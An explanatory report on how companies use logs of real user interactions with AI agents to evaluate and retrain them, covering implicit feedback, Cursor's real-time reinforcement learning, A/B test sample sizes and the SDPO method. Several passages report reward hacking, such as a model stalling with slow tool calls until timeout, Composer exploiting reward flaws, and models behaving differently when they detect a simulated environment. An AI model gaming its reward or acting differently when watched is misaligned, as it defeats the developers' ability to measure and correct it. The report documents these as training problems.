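# Using real-world user interactions with AI agents to improve model behaviour

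## What is recorded when people use an AI agent, and how it can change the agent

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools (files, a web browser, email, payments) to act over many steps with limited human direction. Companies that offer agents keep records of how people use them, and many use these records to change how the agent behaves. Software firms have long used crash reports and click data in a similar way, but records of agent use can contain more, including a person's whole exchange with the agent, the files the agent opened and what the person did with the result. Much of the public evidence concerns coding agents, partly because programmers save their work in a version history, which shows how much of the agent's code was kept.

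### One session and its log

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to make a menu slide open faster. The agent searches the project, opens a file and proposes shortening the menu's fade instead of its slide. The programmer presses "No" and types a complaint. The agent opens another file and proposes a second edit. The programmer accepts it, rewrites one line by hand and commits the result, saving it to the project's permanent history. A small survey about the session appears, and the programmer dismisses it.

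The example is invented, but *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a real one that went worse. The agent kept changing the wrong animation parameter despite repeated corrections.

An interaction log is the stored record of a session like this. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, written for organisations that want to log their staff's use of the coding agent Claude Code, lists the events recorded. For the menu example, they would be roughly as follows.

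| What happened | What the log holds | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer typed a request | A prompt event with time and length, plus the text if the organisation has switched that on | None |
| The agent searched and read files | A result event for each tool call: tool name, success or failure, duration, size of input and output | None |
| The programmer pressed "No" | A decision event marked "reject"; no result event, because the edit never ran | Implicit |
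| The programmer complained | Another prompt event | Implicit |
| The programmer accepted the second edit | A decision event marked "accept", then a result event | Implicit |
| The programmer rewrote one line and committed the rest | Nothing directly; a comparison of the agent's edit with the saved code shows it | Implicit |
| The programmer dismissed the survey | A survey event | Explicit feedback requested, none given |

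An identifier links the events to the prompt that triggered them, so an analyst can reconstruct the sequence. The labels don't always reflect a user's decision. An "accept" may come from a saved rule that allowed the edit without anyone reviewing it, and a separate field shows whether it did. Dismissing a permission prompt without answering counts as a rejection. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code also logged some technical failures of the permission prompt as user rejections, so rejection counts from those logs include software faults.

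Those exports go to the customer's own systems. Anthropic's *Data usage* explains that Anthropic receives the prompts and the model's outputs anyway, because Claude Code has to send them over the network to get an answer. What a company may keep and train on depends on the account. For its Copilot assistant, GitHub lists inputs, outputs the user accepted or modified, the code around the cursor, file names, the structure of the project, navigation patterns and ratings. Users may not picture all of this when they think of "my chats". *The Coding Agent Data Deal* points out that a transcript can also include records of the agent reading their files or running tests on their computer.

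### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down or a star rating. Implicit feedback is a judgement inferred from what the user does, such as keeping an edit, rephrasing a request or complaining. The programmer in the menu session pressed "No" to stop an edit, not to grade a model, so that "No" is implicit feedback even though it looks explicit.

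Users rarely give explicit feedback. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) asked users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, for a rating of one to five stars each time the agent stopped work. Users rated 1,747 of more than 36,000 sessions, or about 5%. The rated sessions had noticeably more user messages than the unrated ones, but the two groups differed little on the other features the researchers checked.

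The feedback options also send different data. According to Anthropic, the survey in Claude Code stores only the rating. If the user agrees to a follow-up request for the transcript, Anthropic keeps it for up to six months and is not allowed to use it for training. The `/feedback` command sends the full conversation, including code, which Anthropic keeps for five years. In the consumer products, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists training among the possible uses.

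Implicit feedback is everywhere by comparison. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues analysed, users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. Counting interruptions as well, the figure is 50.2%. That sounds like an agent failing half the time, yet 87.5% of all sessions in the dataset scored 50 or more out of 100 for overall success. A complaint often concerns one detail of a job that ends well. (A language model assigned both sets of labels, and the researchers warn against taking them at face value.)

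Companies already analyse these signals. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, measures a "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's changes still in the user's code after fixed intervals. Cursor also uses a language model to read the user's replies. The company treats moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success, and pasting in an error printout as a reliable sign of failure. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) looked for similar sentiment in the prompts of 372 users of a coding assistant inside Google.

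It is less clear how far to trust such inferences. Chen and colleagues preferred star ratings, citing earlier research in which implicit signals did not consistently track satisfaction. Kept code can also mislead as a signal, because people keep bad code when they don't check it.

### Four uses of the record

The company behind the agent could use the menu session in several ways. The easiest is to change the agent's instructions or tools and leave the model as it is. Kiro's *The hidden inefficiencies in AI coding (and how we find them)* describes an example from Amazon's coding product. The agent was searching for files with the pattern `*.py`, which in many search tools also covers subfolders, but Kiro's tool needed `**/*.py` for that. Over a quarter of searches silently failed, and agents spent about five extra turns recovering from each failure. Adding one line to the tool's description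 cut the share of wrong patterns from 26.10% to 0.30%. The company can see this kind of fault in the tool results even if no user complains.

The session could also become a test of whether a new version, given the same project and request, changes the slide. Epoch AI describes CursorBench, Cursor's internal test suite, as built from tasks in real user sessions. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns recorded sessions into tasks with a simulated user, then scores the final code and measures how much correction the agent needed. A lighter test, the replay evaluation, gives a new model the opening of a real past conversation and grades how it continues. User ratings help choose what to test. According to *Recursive Model Improvement* (Robinson, 2026), Cursor uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to classify where its model, Composer, needs work. These tests and ratings do not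 change the model by themselves.

Fine-tuning on a corrected answer changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). The developer shows the model the original conversation followed by the answer it should have given, and adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely. The code the programmer finally committed would be a good candidate for the corrected answer. Labour is the bottleneck, because people still do much of the work of reading logs, describing what should improve and selecting examples, according to Feng (2026) in *Learning on the job*. GitHub reports that using interaction data from Microsoft employees raised acceptance rates in several languages, but gives no figures.

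The remaining use is reinforcement learning, which needs no corrected answer, only a score. The score is the reward, the number that training pushes a model to increase. Feng explains the basic loop with a maths question whose answer is known:

1. The model attempts the question.
2. A grader scores the attempt.
3. From a batch of scored attempts, the training software computes a small change to the weights that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.
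4. The changed model replaces the old one and attempts new questions.

A common version, group relative policy optimization, has the model try the same question several times and compares the scores. If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25. Training then reinforces the first attempt, which scored 0.75 above the average, and discourages the other three, which scored 0.25 below it.

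When an agent has live users, their behaviour supplies the reward that a grader would otherwise give. An edit the user keeps might count as +1 and one they reject as −1. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains Composer on signals of this general kind.

A model's "policy" is its current way of choosing what to do. Data are on-policy when they come from the same version of the model that is being trained, so a log from last year's version is off-policy. Such a log shows how people reacted to mistakes the current model may no longer make, and it contains no reactions to the current model's new mistakes.

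Reinforcement learning can also lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. In one training run that Feng describes, a harmless-looking filtering rule discarded any attempt that ran out of time, while an ordinary failure scored zero. On hard problems, the model could therefore avoid a zero by making slow tool calls until time ran out.

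### The people in the data

Some users volunteer their data. The programmers in SWE-chat installed a logging tool and published the logs with their code, and the OpenHands users opted in to data collection. In Anthropic's Development Partner Program, by contrast, an administrator enrols the whole organisation, and Anthropic says all members will be informed. Volunteers are an uneven sample. About 16% of SWE-chat's sessions come from the logging company's own project. SWE-chat also misses sessions in which the programmer discarded everything the agent wrote, because no log is committed. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if such sessions made up 20% of the total and scored zero, the average success rating would drop from 73.2 to 58.6.

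Other users contribute data by default. GitHub announced in March 2026 that from 24 April it would train on interaction data from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opted out (*Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, 2026). Business and Enterprise customers were exempt.

Bad-faith users try to make an agent misbehave or learn the wrong thing, for fun, gain or testing. They can be volunteers or default users, and a company can't tell their motive from a thumbs-down. Companies have a particular interest in these sessions. Anthropic, for example, may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that help enforce its usage policy, regardless of the user's choice about model improvement.

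Third parties are people the agent affects who are neither its users nor its operators, such as a supplier or the recipient of an email. Even the menu session may involve one, if a colleague wrote the file the agent edited. Third parties' words and work enter the log through the agent's tools, and they have no account where they could change a setting. Some rules limit this. For example, Anthropic excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless it is copied into the conversation.

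### Why agents are a different source of data from chatbots

A chatbot's user typically reacts to each answer, but an agent may take many actions before anyone reacts. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues released a trace of their own everyday use of two coding agents, with about 430,000 tool calls in roughly 4,300 sessions, or about 100 per session. A thumbs-down at the end of such a session doesn't show which action was at fault. Language models also have trouble judging these sessions. Chen and colleagues found that standard methods for predicting user satisfaction do well on ordinary dialogue but struggle with records of agents at work.

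Users don't always notice security problems in an agent's code. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic security scanner over committed code and found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in sessions where the agent had written nearly all the code, against 0.12 where people had written it all. Yet users kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in those sessions, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing. A reward based only on kept code would have favoured the sessions with the worse security record.

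Longer tasks also delay feedback. Jackson and colleagues say users usually react within an hour when Composer suggests an edit, and they expect this to take several hours for longer background tasks. They see a benefit in the delay, since users will then judge a finished result rather than a single edit.

The hardest difference to engineer around is that a real session happens only once. To compare four attempts at one question, a developer can reset a simulated computer and let the model try again. But a customer won't have the same conversation four times, and an email or payment that has been sent stays sent. Replaying the user's recorded replies to a new agent doesn't solve the problem either. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) points out that if the user objected because the old agent saved a change too early, the objection makes no sense as a reply to a new agent that waited.

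### Three views and five questions

People who work on these problems disagree about what live use is for. Some consider it the best training signal available, because real users and tasks don't have to be simulated. Others value it mainly for finding failures, including through live trials, which are deployments run mainly to observe how an agent behaves with real people, money or institutions. A well-known example is Anthropic's Project Vend, in which an agent ran a small shop. A third group holds that people must agree before a company involves them, whatever it hopes to learn. These views can be combined, but the people who hold them disagree on five questions. Does training on user approval produce better behaviour, or only behaviour that users approve of? Do bad-faith users improve a model or corrupt it? Could simulations, replayed conversations and volunteers replace live trials? Does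 a default setting amount to consent, and does the data stay private? Which research rules, if any, apply when a company experiments on the public?

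## The case for training on live use

The developers who make the strongest case for training on live use also rely heavily on simulation. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, mainly in simulated projects, and Jackson and colleagues, who work there, say this has gone very well. However, they argue that simulation can copy a programmer's computer almost exactly but can't copy the programmer, so a model trained only in simulation first encounters part of its job after release. They call this "train-test mismatch" and train on real sessions to remove it.

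### What a simulation leaves out

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training environment that closely copies the real product. Each practice task runs on its own virtual machine, which can include a browser and a desktop. The agent uses much the same tools as it does in the product, supported by a duplicate of Cursor's live servers. A filter controls what the agent can reach on the internet to limit effects on the outside world.

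Practice runs mostly leave out the user. Cursor formally describes one as a prompt followed by a series of actions, each with a tool response. Nobody presses "No" halfway through, as the programmer in the menu session did, or realises on seeing the first draft that they wanted something else. A second language model could play the programmer, but then the agent would learn to satisfy that model, even where it differs from a person.

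Real requests also differ from those in public benchmarks. CursorBench takes its tasks from the sessions of Cursor's own engineers. Its median task description has 390 characters, against 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks Cursor compared it with. Its median solution changes 181 lines of code, against 7 to 10. This difference alone doesn't require live training, since a developer can save real requests and build practice tasks from them. But the developer can't record how programmers react to a new model's work until they use the model.

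Small differences between practice and work can matter a lot. In one training run that Feng describes, network faults made about 10% of tool calls fail, and the model's responses kept getting shorter although nothing in the reward favoured short ones. If a single failed call ruins an attempt, an attempt with five calls survives 59% of the time and one with twenty calls only 12%, so the model scored better by doing less. Feng's remedy is to train inside the customer's own workflow, where the training company only records the requests to the model and its responses. The model still picks up the quirks of its surroundings, but they are the ones it will work with. (Federico Cassano of Cursor mentions a stranger problem in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*: a model can sometimes tell that its environment is fake, and it behaves differently there.)

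### A first version for autocomplete

Cursor tried live training on a simpler product first. Its Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

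0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15. The model maximises its reward by making no suggestion when the chance is below 25%, and nobody has to label the doubtful cases in advance.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes over the same amount of work, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions, which was Cursor's goal.

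### The five-hour loop

Jackson and colleagues described the equivalent for Composer in March 2026. They call it "real-time RL", for reinforcement learning.

A round starts with the Cursor program on the programmer's computer, which records how the programmer responds and translates this into signals. Jackson and colleagues don't publish the translation rules, but RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* gives an example from an open-source autocomplete plugin. The plugin counts pressing Tab as accepting a suggestion, and counts making another edit or letting ten seconds pass without pressing Tab as rejecting it. If someone spends eleven seconds reading a good suggestion, the plugin therefore records a rejection.

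Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from sessions with the current version of Composer and converts them into rewards. It needs this much data because a single session is poor evidence of how well the model did. A programmer may reject a good edit after changing plans, or praise an easy job and complain about a hard one. Nobody can rerun a live session to compare attempts, so these distortions have to average out over a large batch.

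Next, the training software calculates how to adjust all of Composer's weights in response to the rewards. The new version could still be worse in ways the rewards didn't capture, so Cursor checks it for significant regressions using test suites that include CursorBench. Cursor also has tests for particular behaviours, such as how a model handles an interruption, or whether it leaves the code alone when the user only asked a question.

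If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to people who use "Auto", the setting that chooses a model for them. The whole round takes about five hours, so Composer can change several times a day. Cursor can send out new versions quickly because most of the model stays the same. In Composer 2's simulated training, the changes from one step to the next compressed to a few gigabytes for a model with about a trillion weights.

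### Why the loop has to be fast

The speed keeps the data on-policy. Jain gives the mathematical reason, a result called the policy gradient theorem:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for the situation, a for the action, π for the probability that the model takes that action, and R for the reward. The left side is the direction of weight change that raises the average reward, J, fastest. The right side is an average that a developer can estimate from logs. For each logged action, the training software finds the weight change that would make the action more likely and multiplies it by the reward the action received.

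The average, E, has to be taken over the current model's actions, so the existing log becomes off-policy once the weights change. Suppose users complained that an old version rewrote whole files, and training has since taught the agent to edit single lines. More training on last month's log would discourage a habit the model has mostly lost. Jackson and colleagues warn that off-policy training is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

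Developers can partly correct for old data by giving more weight to actions that the new model is more likely to take than the old one was. But in a long agent session, these corrections multiply. If the new model is 5% more likely to take each of 100 logged actions, the session gets a weight of about 130 (1.05¹⁰⁰), and a few such sessions can outweigh all the others.

Cursor avoids most of this by collecting fresh reactions after every release. The cycle for Tab took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025. In simulated training, Cursor even loads new weights partway through a practice run, so later steps come from a more recent version of the model than earlier ones.

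### Composer's results

Cursor evaluated the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, an experiment that gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Jackson and colleagues report these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

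These are the company's own figures. Jackson and colleagues don't report the baselines, sample sizes or confidence intervals that would show how much of each change could be due to chance. They also don't say how long an edit had to last to count as persisting.

Cursor has enough traffic to measure small changes precisely, so the improvements are probably real, but it is harder to tell whether they amount to better code. Part of the reward came from Composer's edits, so the test may have measured something close to what training was optimizing. Composer had also twice learned to exploit flaws in that reward before Cursor fixed them.

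Most of the improvement still seems to come from training in simulation. Composer 1.5 scored 44.2% on CursorBench and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. Cursor credits the increase to further pretraining (more general training on code) and to reinforcement learning on simulated tasks. This gain can't be compared directly with the one in the A/B test, because the benchmark and the test measure different things. But live training seems more useful for refining a capable model than for building one.

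Cursor has since expanded both sources of data. It trained Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. It also supplied trillions of tokens of its own data, including interactions between programmers and agents, for Grok 4.5, a joint model with SpaceXAI released two months later. Training on these stored interactions differs from real-time RL because the users were reacting to earlier models. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026) and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

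### How much traffic a small gain needs

A rough formula gives the number of interactions an A/B test needs in each group:

n ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*)/δ²

Here *p* is the baseline rate and δ is the difference to detect. The 16 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist and a 20% risk of missing one that does. (In standard statistical units these correspond to 1.96 and 0.84, and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is 15.7.)

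Suppose 80% of Composer's edits persisted before the change. Cursor hasn't published the real figure. A relative gain of 2.28% would raise the rate to about 81.8%, so δ is 0.8 × 0.0228 = 0.01824. The formula then gives 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.01824², or about 7,700 interactions per group and 15,400 in total. The answer depends heavily on the assumed baseline:

| Change to detect | Assumed baseline | Interactions per group |
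|---|---|---|
| Persisting edits, +2.28% | 80% | 7,700 |
| Persisting edits, +2.28% | 50% | 30,800 |
| Dissatisfied follow-ups, −3.13% | 10% | 147,000 |
| Persisting edits, +10% | 80% | 400 |

The figure of 7,700 interactions also assumes that they are independent, but edits by the same programmer aren't. If each programmer contributes twenty edits, and the outcomes of the same programmer's edits have a correlation of 0.1, the number needed rises to about 22,000.

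Cursor can reach these numbers easily. Tab receives 15,400 requests in under four seconds, although it doesn't show a suggestion for all of them. A developer with a few hundred users can detect a 10% improvement but will have trouble distinguishing a 2% improvement from none, which matters because a method like Cursor's probably works by accumulating small improvements. A small developer will also have trouble collecting enough data for each training batch. It can keep the data on-policy by leaving the model unchanged while it collects enough sessions, but it might then manage only a few updates a year.

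Jackson and colleagues hope to tailor Composer to particular organisations, whose code may be quite different from code elsewhere. But each organisation would supply only a fraction of the traffic, so a model tailored to one of them would have less data to learn from.

### A slower loop with people in it

*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA spent three months improving its workplace assistant, NVInfo, with much less feedback. Shukla and colleagues published the work in the industry track of EACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. NVInfo serves more than 30,000 employees. About 800 of them use it in a given week, asking around 2,000 distinct questions. A language model called the router sends each question to one of seven specialised components, which cover subjects such as company policies, holidays and the cafeteria menu. Another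 step rephrases questions before the assistant searches for documents.

Employees gave 1,224 ratings in the three months, 729 thumbs-up and 495 thumbs-down. At that rate, collecting 15,400 ratings for an A/B test would take over three years, so the team looked for specific faults instead.

One employee asked the assistant how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada has, and its router sent the question to the component for public holidays instead of the one for policies. Another asked about the "RESS planning team", which the assistant expanded to "Resource Planning team", although RESS stands for Real Estate & Site Services. A thumbs-down alone wouldn't have shown whether the routing, the search or the final answer was at fault.

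To find more routing errors, Shukla and colleagues had a language model review the router's choices. It flagged 140, but only 32 were wrong, so without a check on the flags the team would have changed 108 correct choices. They added the 32 corrections to 729 original examples, removed duplicates and used 60% of the remaining 685 to fine-tune a model with 8 billion weights. The new router matched the 96% accuracy of the old one, which had 70 billion weights, and cut routing time from 0.26 to 0.08 seconds.

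The 96% score may be weak evidence of better routing, though the cost saving is real. The 729 original examples appear to be the thumbs-up answers, with the old router's choices counted as correct. If so, the old router's score was nearly fixed in advance, since 729 is 95.8% of the 761 examples before duplicates were removed. The new router's score would then mainly show that it imitates the old one well.

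To address the rephrasing fault, Shukla and colleagues read 250 complaints by hand, found ten bad rephrasings and chose four as patterns. A large language model used these to generate 5,000 artificial examples, and the team fine-tuned a smaller model on most of them. Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 77.5%, and the rephrasing step took 1.1 seconds instead of 1.9. But they measured accuracy on 500 of the artificial examples, not on employees' questions. By the formula above, reliably detecting a gap of that size requires roughly 2,260 examples per model, though fewer can be enough when both models answer the same questions.

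Shukla and colleagues attributed 8.5% of the complaints to the two faults combined. They do not report whether employees gave fewer thumbs-downs afterwards. The speed gains would also have been hard to notice, since they cut only about one second from a response that had taken around twelve.

Reading complaints still has an advantage over Cursor's loop, because it shows why the assistant failed. The team learned that its assistant didn't understand company acronyms, which it could have fixed without any training. But Shukla and colleagues found even 250 complaints too slow to review by hand, and company policy restricted the storage of complete questions and answers, which limited what they could analyse.

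### When the task takes hours

Longer tasks will make feedback rarer as well as later. Jackson and colleagues are counting on each piece of feedback being clearer, since it will concern a finished result. In March 2026, they were still adapting their loop to this change.

The number of interactions an A/B test needs is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the two versions. If feedback arrives a tenth as often, the test takes the same time only if the measured difference is about three times as large (√10 ≈ 3.2), with the baseline rate unchanged. Feedback on whether a finished feature works may distinguish a good agent from a mediocre one that much better than feedback on whether each line of code was kept, but no published results support this yet.

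Long tasks are also hard to fit into the five-hour cycle. An agent that starts a six-hour job may finish after a newer version has replaced it, so the user's feedback applies to the old version. Cursor could wait for this feedback and release less often, or train on slightly off-policy data.

Even a clear result doesn't show which of several hundred steps contributed to it. In simulated training, Cursor applies the final reward to everything the model wrote during the run, including the summaries it makes for itself when its memory fills up. Useful and wasted steps therefore get the same reward, and it takes many runs to tell them apart. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added feedback aimed at specific steps. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) gives the example of a model that calls a tool it doesn't have. The training system inserts a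 reminder of the available tools at that point and trains the model towards what it would have done with the reminder.

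## Methods that learn from what users say next

Cursor's real-time RL reduces a user's complaint to part of a single number, which usually discards useful detail. In the menu session, the programmer could have told the agent to leave the fade alone and shorten the slide, but a reward of −1 doesn't include those instructions. A language model can often fix a mistake after reading such a message, without any change to its weights. Several research groups therefore use the user's next message to train the model to give the better answer the first time.

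Researchers were interested in users' replies before current chatbots existed. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a chatbot trained with a reward that included scores for sentiment and laughter in the user's replies, since these scores tended to rise and fall with users' votes. This approach reduces each reply to a number, while newer methods try to use its content.

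### Two public collections of conversations

Companies rarely publish their logs, so much of this research relies on the dataset from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). The researchers offered people free access to chatbots running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to collect and publish their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they gathered 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. A larger release runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only the part before September 2024 because of huge spikes in activity that doesn't look like conversation.

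WildChat contains conversations with a chatbot rather than an agent. In a sample of English conversations, about 62% of opening requests were for help with writing and 7% for help with code. About 41% of all conversations went beyond one exchange, and only those can include a user's reaction to an answer.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort WildChat's user messages by type. GPT-4o classed 26.51% as another attempt at the same request with feedback, such as a correction or an added detail. Only 1.25% were praise, and most of the rest opened a conversation or moved on to something new. After the fifth turn, the share with feedback rose to 83.15%, so the longest conversations are mostly people trying to get a better answer.

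*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a smaller collection drawn from WildChat. The researchers had GPT-4 look for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision or a complaint about a factual error. GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in 13,582 of 148,715 multi-turn conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. The researchers compared its labels with those of human experts using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, about the same as between the experts.

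By this count, users expressed dissatisfaction in about 4% of messages, far below Jin and colleagues' 26.51%. The two groups used different samples and definitions (adding a detail isn't necessarily a complaint), but the gap shows that the amount of feedback researchers find depends greatly on how they define it.

Shi and colleagues then built 20,281 training examples, each with a worse and a better answer. GPT-4 summarised what the user seemed to want, for example short and direct answers, and a model wrote the better answer with this summary in its instructions. The users never saw the better answers. In a check of 500 samples, over 70% of GPT-4's improved answers fitted the summarised preferences better than the originals did, compared with about half for smaller models. The researchers discarded the smaller models' failures.

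### SDPO compares an answer with hindsight

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which trains a model on the conversations without needing a written summary or a better answer. Distillation means training one model to imitate another. In SDPO, a model learns to imitate how it would itself behave after reading the user's reply.

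The method splits each conversation into triples (x, y, o), where x is the conversation up to and including the user's request, y is the model's answer, and o is the user's next message. In one of the paper's examples, x is a request to answer YES or NO to "Is water wet?", y is "YES, water is wet." and o is "I said YES or NO only."

The training software calculates the probability of each token in y twice, without having the model generate a new answer. The first time, the prompt contains only x, as it did when the model wrote y. This gives the model's ordinary policy, π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎), where yᵢ is the token at position i and y₍<ᵢ₎ are the tokens before it. The second time, the prompt also contains o, with a note that o is a future message from the user and should guide the answer. This gives the hindsight policy, π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎).

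The difference between the two scores is the token's advantage:

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)

Suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.20 originally and 0.05 in hindsight. Its advantage is log 0.05 − log 0.20 = log 0.25, or about −1.39. If the probability of "YES" rose from 0.60 to 0.75, its advantage would be about +0.22. The user's single complaint therefore counts against the comma and in favour of "YES", whereas a thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer.

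Each token's score is also conditional on the earlier tokens. Once the model has written "YES, water is", the word "wet" may be likely under both policies, in which case its advantage is close to zero.

The update is a version of the policy gradient that Cursor used for Tab, with a separate advantage for each token in place of one reward for the whole action:

−∇L(θ) = E[Σᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) · Aᵢ]

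The training software treats each Aᵢ as a fixed number while it computes the change to the weights. L is the total distance between the ordinary policy and the hindsight policy, measured by KL divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. In the example, suppose the model's only alternative to the comma was to stop, so that stopping had a probability of 0.80 originally and 0.95 in hindsight. The distance at that position is

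0.20 × log(0.20/0.05) + 0.80 × log(0.80/0.95) ≈ 0.14

The distance falls to zero when the two policies agree, meaning the model already answers as it would after reading the complaint.

Many replies have nothing to do with the previous answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues plotted the advantages for 24 conversations, some with relevant replies and some without. The advantages stayed close to zero when a user received a draft email and then asked for 27 × 4. When the user instead asked for a formal rewrite, casual words in the draft, such as "Hey", got large negative advantages.

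The formal rewrite also shows a risk with SDPO. The method treats the request as evidence against the first draft, even if the user wanted both versions or decided on a formal tone only after seeing the draft. If many people share the model, the change also affects those who like casual emails.

Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that SDPO serves the user's interests. They assume that users choose replies according to an unstated reward, r, and that the model updates on a reply as a perfect statistician would. Under these assumptions, which they call idealised, the average advantage of a whole answer equals r(x, y) − log Z(x, y), where Z is a normalising term. Z depends on the answer, so a higher advantage doesn't always mean a higher reward. For example, if an answer pleased the user equally whatever they said next, the two terms would cancel and the advantage would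 be zero. The main evidence for SDPO is therefore its experiments.

### What SDPO achieved on logged conversations

About 14,000 of the WildFeedback conversations include a reply from the user to an answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues cut them into roughly 50,000 triples and trained four small open models on them, two from the Qwen3 family and two from Olmo3. They tested each model before and after training:

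| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare answers to general requests, correcting for length. IFEval tests how well a model follows explicit instructions, and the hard prompts cover maths and coding. Qwen3-8B also improved at creative writing, from 13.7 to 16.2. The researchers give no margins of error for these scores, so the Olmo3 gains of a few tenths of a point could be noise.

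Qwen3-4B gained the most on AlpacaEval but got worse at maths and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models are less reliable at working out what a user's reply implies about the model's answer. This plausibly limits the method, because the model is effectively its own teacher.

The conversations in WildFeedback had already been selected for clear reactions, so the researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on a random sample of WildChat of the same size. The AlpacaEval score rose by 1.4 points instead of 2.6, and the hard-prompt score fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Unfiltered conversations still helped somewhat, but the filtering seems to account for much of the benefit.

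Kleine Buening and colleagues also checked whether the models were copying the logged answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on those answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so imitation can't explain the gains. They don't report a more direct test, which would pair each answer with a reply from someone else's conversation. If training on these mismatched pairs helped as much, the content of the replies wouldn't be responsible for the gains.

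### The problem with other models' answers

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers in these conversations, so the data are off-policy for Qwen and Olmo. The SDPO update therefore averages over the GPT models' answers instead of those of the model being trained.

Suppose GPT-3.5 opened half of its answers with an apology and Qwen opened only 2% of its answers that way. Training Qwen on GPT-3.5's logs would then address apologies 25 times as often as Qwen's own behaviour warrants.

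The logs don't contain the GPT models' probabilities, so the usual reweighting for off-policy data isn't possible. Kleine Buening and colleagues tried to approximate these probabilities by training a model to imitate the logged answers, but this made no meaningful difference in preliminary experiments. They settled for an objective they describe as biased.

A company could avoid the bias by applying SDPO to conversations with its own current model. The researchers ran experiments of this kind, but with simulated users.

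In one experiment, Qwen3-8B simulated a user who liked concise, casual answers suitable for beginners, and Qwen3-4B learned from the replies. The trained model beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions, and in over 95% after 200. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences, the model adapted. In a longer experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the user, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each, and retained the earlier ones.

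These experiments show that SDPO can quickly learn a consistent preference, but learning from real people is harder. The simulated user commented on every answer, and only on style, whereas a real person may rarely mention style and may also complain about factual errors. The model that played the user also judged the results, using the same description of the user's tastes and an instruction to ignore factual accuracy.

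### Rewriting the answer and remembering the user

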